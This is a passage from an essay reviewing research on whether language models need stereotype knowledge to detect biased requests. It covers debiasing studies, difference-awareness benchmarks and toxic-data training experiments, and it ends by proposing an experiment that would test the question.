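The refitting results for INLP and LEACE are only a weak version of the second test, because the researchers trained a new classifier but didn't retrain the language model. BiasUnlearn's second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, also compares the probabilities of paired sentences, so it isn't very unfamiliar. BiasUnlearn also reduced bias on BBQ, but the models remained much more biased on its ambiguous questions than on those with enough information to answer.

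A model could pass the first test if it still held a stereotype but represented it differently, and it could pass the third if the researchers chose the wrong tasks. If it passed all four, the results would be much harder to explain unless the stereotype had been removed. The last test also needs to measure whether the model can still recognize stereotypes in users' requests, which general benchmarks seldom do. A model that had lost the link between nurses and women might no longer detect when a request relies on that link.

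## Does a model need stereotype knowledge to recognise biased requests?

One argument for leaving stereotype knowledge in a model is that the model might not notice biased requests without it. Sun and colleagues, who reduced bias in Llama 3 by strengthening its representation of race, warn that suppressing sensitive concepts can make a model worse at detecting bias. They didn't test detection directly, and almost nobody else seems to have tested it for stereotypes. Most of the relevant evidence concerns toxic language.

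### The recognition argument

Suppose an employer gives a chatbot a stack of CVs for a site manager's job and writes, "Leave out anyone who'd get emotional under pressure or dash off whenever the school calls." The instruction names no group, but many people would recognise it as a way to exclude women, and mothers in particular. The argument has four steps:

1. To refuse a biased request, a model must recognise that the request is biased.
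2. Many biased requests are indirect, like this one.
3. To recognise an indirect request, the model must know which group people link with which trait. Here it must know that people link women with emotion and childcare.
4. Deleting that knowledge would therefore make the model worse at refusing biased requests.

The first step is too strong. Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can refuse without recognising any harm. A chatbot that refused every request to rank applicants would never help this employer discriminate, but it would also be useless for hiring. A model needs to recognise biased requests in order to refuse only those and still help with the rest.

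A model can also be safe without refusing. If it has no link between women and emotion, it might look for evidence of calmness in each CV and treat men and women alike. Deleting the stereotype would then remove the danger along with the model's ability to detect it. But deletion doesn't protect people who read the output. If the employer asks for a job advert with the same wording, a model without the stereotype can still write it, and women who read it may conclude that they aren't wanted.

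The second step is plausible, although it's hard to say how common such requests are. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) point out in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* that biased text can consist entirely of words that are harmless on their own, so lists of banned words don't prevent it.

High scores on hate speech tests are weak evidence that a model can recognise indirect requests. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four classifiers based on language models each exceeded 0.95 balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless text equal weight, on HateCheck, a benchmark that includes template sentences such as "I hate" followed by the name of a group. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) changed only the group in such sentences and found that classifiers rated them as more hateful when they mentioned gay people, Black people or Muslims, and less hateful when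 they mentioned women or disabled people. The employer's instruction contains no group name, so a classifier would not have that cue.

The third step is the hardest to test. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, write that a model must be aware of the association between women and shopping to recognise stereotypes about it. They offer this as a reason for their test design, not as a finding.

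The step also mixes facts with stereotypes. A model could work out that the remark about school will mostly affect mothers from the fact that mothers usually do the childcare. It needs to know a stereotype only for the remark about emotion. An experiment that deleted the stereotype and then tested the model on the employer's whole instruction could therefore fail to detect the loss, because the model could still object to the remark about school.

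### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

The recognition argument requires a model to know stereotypes, but not to be disposed to act on them. A sociologist who studies prejudice can know that some people think women are too emotional to run a building site without being disposed to rate a woman lower herself. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research, including a 1989 study by Devine, that associates awareness of bias with less reliance on biased judgements.

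Whether removing a stereotype from a model also removes its ability to recognise biased requests depends on how the model stores the stereotype. In the approximation output bias ≈ *g* × *k*, *g* is the gap in the encoded association and *k* is the effect of that association on the output, which can differ between tasks. An ideal model might have *k* near 0 when it ranks applicants and a large *k* when it checks a request for bias. If both tasks use the same *g*, reducing it to 0 removes both the bias and the ability to detect it. In that case, a developer should want a model that keeps the association but suppresses it in decisions.

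The network might instead represent "people assume nurses are women" separately from its own tendency to continue a sentence about a nurse with "she". Researchers could then remove the tendency and keep the knowledge. Training on text may make this separation harder, because even a sentence that criticises the stereotype puts "nurse" near "women". In the fixed word vectors that Gonen and Goldberg studied, such a sentence would probably strengthen the link between the two words. A language model processes whole sentences, so it is more likely to learn the difference between a belief and a report of that belief.

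Schick and colleagues' debiasing method illustrates how one association can serve both purposes. They run the model on a text normally, then again after a sentence saying that the text discriminates against people because of, say, their gender. For each possible next word *w*, they compute

Δ(*w*) = *p*(*w* | text) − *p*(*w* | warning + text)

Suppose the model continues "She worked as a" with "nurse" 10% of the time, and 25% of the time after the warning. Δ is then −0.15. The method treats this as a sign of bias and lowers the probability of "nurse". If the model had no link between women and nursing, the warning should not make "nurse" more likely, and the method would leave its probability unchanged, but there would also be less bias to correct.

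*I CAN Debias* (2026) proposes a similar sequence inside aligned models. When a model processes a token, its attention components use "queries" and "keys" to select earlier tokens and "values" to determine what information to take from them. The paper found neurons that help models correct their own bias, mostly in later layers. More of these neurons were in the values than in the keys (about 29–32% against 22–23%). The paper hypothesises that matching queries with keys activates biased associations, which the neurons in the values then counteract. If so, the model activates the stereotype before correcting it, but the neurons' location is only indirect evidence for this.

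### Can general rules do the job?

A model might not need to know any stereotypes if it follows a general rule such as "treat applicants alike". That rule is enough to reject "Leave out the women". The model could also check its own decisions against the rule by changing the name on a CV and seeing whether the result stays the same.

Pan and colleagues provide some evidence that general knowledge about bias is useful. They asked three instruction-tuned models yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone shows racial bias by thinking that people of one race are better at solving problems. The 225 questions combined 25 traits, three question types and three dimensions (race, gender and religion). They found the neurons that contributed most to the expected answers, and multiplied those neurons' activity by a constant while the models did other tasks.

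Across several bias benchmarks, this method had the best average rank (2.1) of the eight methods compared. A set of 45 questions worked about as well as the full set. None of the questions mentions a particular race, so a model could answer them all without knowing which race people stereotype as worse at solving problems. The result fits the idea that general rules are enough, provided the neurons do more than promote the words "yes" and "no". But these benchmarks test whether a model's own answers are biased, not whether it can spot a biased request.

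The equality rule fails on the employer's instruction, which applies the same criteria to every applicant and so appears to treat them alike. A stricter rule that every criterion must be relevant to the job would work better, since a call from a school is irrelevant to whether someone can manage a building site. The remark about emotion might still pass, because staying calm under pressure is relevant to that job.

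Rules about relevance also don't help much with tasks that don't involve making a decision. A joke about a colleague who counts every penny is usually harmless, but if the colleague is Jewish, the joke repeats an old antisemitic stereotype. A model that treated every colleague alike would have to write both jokes or refuse both.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark around cases where treating groups alike is a mistake. It has eight sets of 2,000 questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them the same in the other half.

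One question describes two men in a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair. Someone asks who couldn't understand the discussion, and the model has to say which answer would be the more harmful assumption. The correct choice is the man in the wheelchair, because that assumption matches a stereotype about disabled people. Choosing "equally harmful" counts as wrong.

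Two of the eight sets test judgements like this about harmful assumptions or phrases. Others depend on facts or values, for example whether an employer with a rule against headwear has to accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap. A low score on those sets is weak evidence about whether a model knows stereotypes.

The benchmark uses two measures. Let *A* be the number of times the model picks the correct group when it should distinguish between groups, and *F* the number of times it picks either group when it should treat them alike. With 1,000 questions of each type, the scores are

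difference awareness = *A* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *F*)

Random guessing scores about 1/3 on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. If the correct group were always the more disadvantaged one, a model could score a perfect 1 on difference awareness by choosing that group every time, without any stereotype knowledge. Its contextual awareness would be 1,000 / 2,000, or 0.5. A high difference awareness score alone is therefore weak evidence of stereotype knowledge.

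Wang and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on earlier fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on either of the new measures. More capable models tended to have better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

The researchers then tested three of the larger models with four prompts designed to reduce bias. In nearly every case, the prompts reduced difference awareness. Some models had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation but, when told to be fair, said that neither gender was. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so these models must still have had the information but stopped using it because of the prompts.

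Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models in general can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They split each question into two stages. The model first decides whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answers with that decision in its context. Across ten models and four of Wang and colleagues' sets, this method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set.

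The gain doesn't show that the models correctly identified when a stereotype mattered. In the first stage, Llama 3 8B classified at least 98.9% of cases in every set as requiring different treatment, although that was correct for only half of them. On the two sets about harmful assumptions and phrases, replacing the first-stage decision with either the correct or the incorrect one barely changed the final answers.

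Zhang and colleagues also switched off neurons in seven open models, choosing the 100 in each layer whose activity changed most when they swapped the first-stage decision. On questions that called for different treatment, this reduced correct answers by an average of 17.11%, more than switching off random neurons did. But the questions were about which groups need better representation in an occupation, and the neurons may simply help the model read the decision in its prompt. The test didn't remove a stereotype and check whether the model could still recognise it.

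### Toxic training data and toxicity detection

Schick and colleagues tested whether models without alignment training can recognise harmful text. They showed GPT-2 and T5 models sentences that GPT-2 had written, asked "Does the above text contain a threat?" or a similar question, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They tested six attributes, using 20,000 sentences for each, and took the correct labels from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer.

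The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, while GPT-2 XL was right 72.7% of the time on average and the largest T5 model 87.3%. Recognition can therefore come from pretraining, and it improves with model size. Of the six attributes tested, only "identity attack", which means hateful language about someone's identity, comes close to stereotyping. The other five were types of offensive language such as threats and swearing. The labels came from Perspective API and are imperfect, since its toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings on a small sample.

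Filtering experiments are a more direct test because they change what a model can learn. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) concludes that developers may have to choose between a model that identifies toxicity better and one that generates less of it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues started from this trade-off and tested whether toxic data could make later alignment easier.

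Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. The researchers trained two models on each mixture.

Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose. The researchers also trained linear probes to recognise toxic text from the attention heads, the separate units within each layer's attention component. Average probe accuracy was higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads had unusually high accuracy.

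They suggest that toxicity shares directions with unrelated concepts when a model has seen few toxic examples. They measured this sharing in a toy model as the largest absolute cosine similarity between one feature's direction and any other's. This similarity fell as they added examples of a rare feature. A more distinct direction should be easier to steer without damaging other abilities.

The steering results support this. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups.

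| Training data | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text only | 41.40 | 36.30 | 28.31 | 19.82 |
| With 10% 4chan text | 49.50 | 16.25 | 8.19 | 2.63 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before steering but much less toxic afterwards. Strong steering did more damage to its ability to predict ordinary text, but weak steering made it less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, with less damage. Preference training also worked better when the training data included 4chan text. After DPO, toxicity was 27.45 with 10% 4chan text and 38.86 with none. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller (37.62 against 39.27).

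These results show that toxic examples help a model recognise toxicity, but not that it needs them. Even the model trained only on filtered text scored 41.40 for toxicity, so it had learned something about toxic language. The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total, and moderate amounts of 4chan text improved their general knowledge. Adding the same amount of harmless forum text instead would show how much of the improvement in detection came from the toxic content.

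The findings on toxicity may not apply to stereotypes either. ToxiGen includes implicit hate speech against 13 demographic groups, so the detection result is more relevant to stereotypes than a test on swear words would be. But 4chan posts mix stereotypes with slurs, threats and general abuse, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Removing a stereotype without losing related knowledge

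Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, come fairly close to testing the argument's last step. They ask whether removing a stereotype also damages a model's ability to recognise people's groups from their names.

Researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-IT lists of eight names or professions and asked it to write a label such as "Female" or "Black" beside each one. Before any intervention, it labelled 87.3% of names correctly by gender and 94.9% by race. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find features that affected the labels and set those features to zero. They measured bias in the profession task by how far the labels departed from equal shares.

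Removing the features that contributed most to the labels reduced gender and race stereotypes about professions without reducing the model's accuracy on names. In one case, bias fell by 6% and accuracy on names rose by 0.75%. The link between gender and professions therefore seems at least partly separable from demographic information. But removing features chosen in the same way for a task about education and professions made the bias worse.

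The experiment separates a stereotype from knowledge of people's groups, but the recognition argument concerns knowledge of the stereotype itself. The model might label a nurse as female less often yet retain the information that people expect nurses to be women. Shan and Mueller could test this by altering the same features, asking the model which gender people usually associate with nursing, and then showing it a request that relies on that association.

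Other debiasing studies could add a similar test with little extra work. Liu and colleagues checked general abilities after unlearning, and *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* checked software-engineering tasks after suppressing an average of one to three neurons for each type of stereotype. A model could do well on both checks and still fail to recognise the bias in the employer's instruction.

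### An experiment that would test necessity

No published experiment appears to have erased a stereotype from a model and then measured whether the model still recognises requests based on it. Existing evidence most strongly supports the claim that knowledge of toxicity helps a model recognise toxic content, and less directly supports a similar benefit from general knowledge about bias. It doesn't establish that a model needs to know particular stereotypes to recognise biased requests.

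To settle the question, researchers could erase one stereotype from a model, such as the belief that women are too emotional for management, and then test the model on matched requests. A direct request might be "Leave out the women", a coded one "Leave out anyone who'd get emotional", and a harmless one "Leave out anyone who has never managed a crew". The researchers would ask the model whether each request could unfairly disadvantage a group, and separately record whether it refused. The table illustrates possible results, using invented percentages of requests that the model flags as biased.

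| Model | Direct | Coded | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 95 | 80 | 10 |
| After erasure, if the knowledge is necessary | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| After erasure, if it is useful but not necessary | 95 | 45 | 10 |
| After erasure, if general rules are enough | 95 | 80 | 10 |

If detection of direct requests also fell, the erasure would probably have damaged the model's general ability to recognise bias. As a second check, detection of coded requests based on other stereotypes should stay at 80%. Researchers should also measure the method's side effects by erasing an unrelated association of similar strength, such as one between months and weather.

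The researchers would have to confirm that they had erased the knowledge and not just the disposition. The model should be unable to say which group people stereotype as emotional, even when the question is harmless and the model doesn't refuse to answer. A second version should lose only the disposition, so that it rates men and women as equally calm but can still describe the stereotype. If this version detected coded requests as well as the original did, knowledge without the disposition would be enough to detect them.

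Another useful test would be to put the missing knowledge back in the prompt, with a sentence such as "Some people stereotype women as too emotional to manage others." If the model could then recognise biased requests again, it would need access to the knowledge but wouldn't need to store it in its weights. Developers could then erase the stereotype from the weights and describe it in the prompt whenever the model had to screen a request.

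Training small models from scratch would avoid the difficulty of erasing what a model has already learned. Researchers could swap gendered words in half of the ordinary text, so that women and men appeared equally often as nurses and engineers, but leave unchanged any text that describes or criticises stereotypes. The model could then learn what people believe about nurses without learning to assume that nurses are women. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, so the amount of computing would be manageable, but a model of that size might be too weak to recognise coded requests. If the model did recognise them, and assigned the weddings workshop to Julia no more often than to Ben, that would show that a network can learn a stereotype without applying it.
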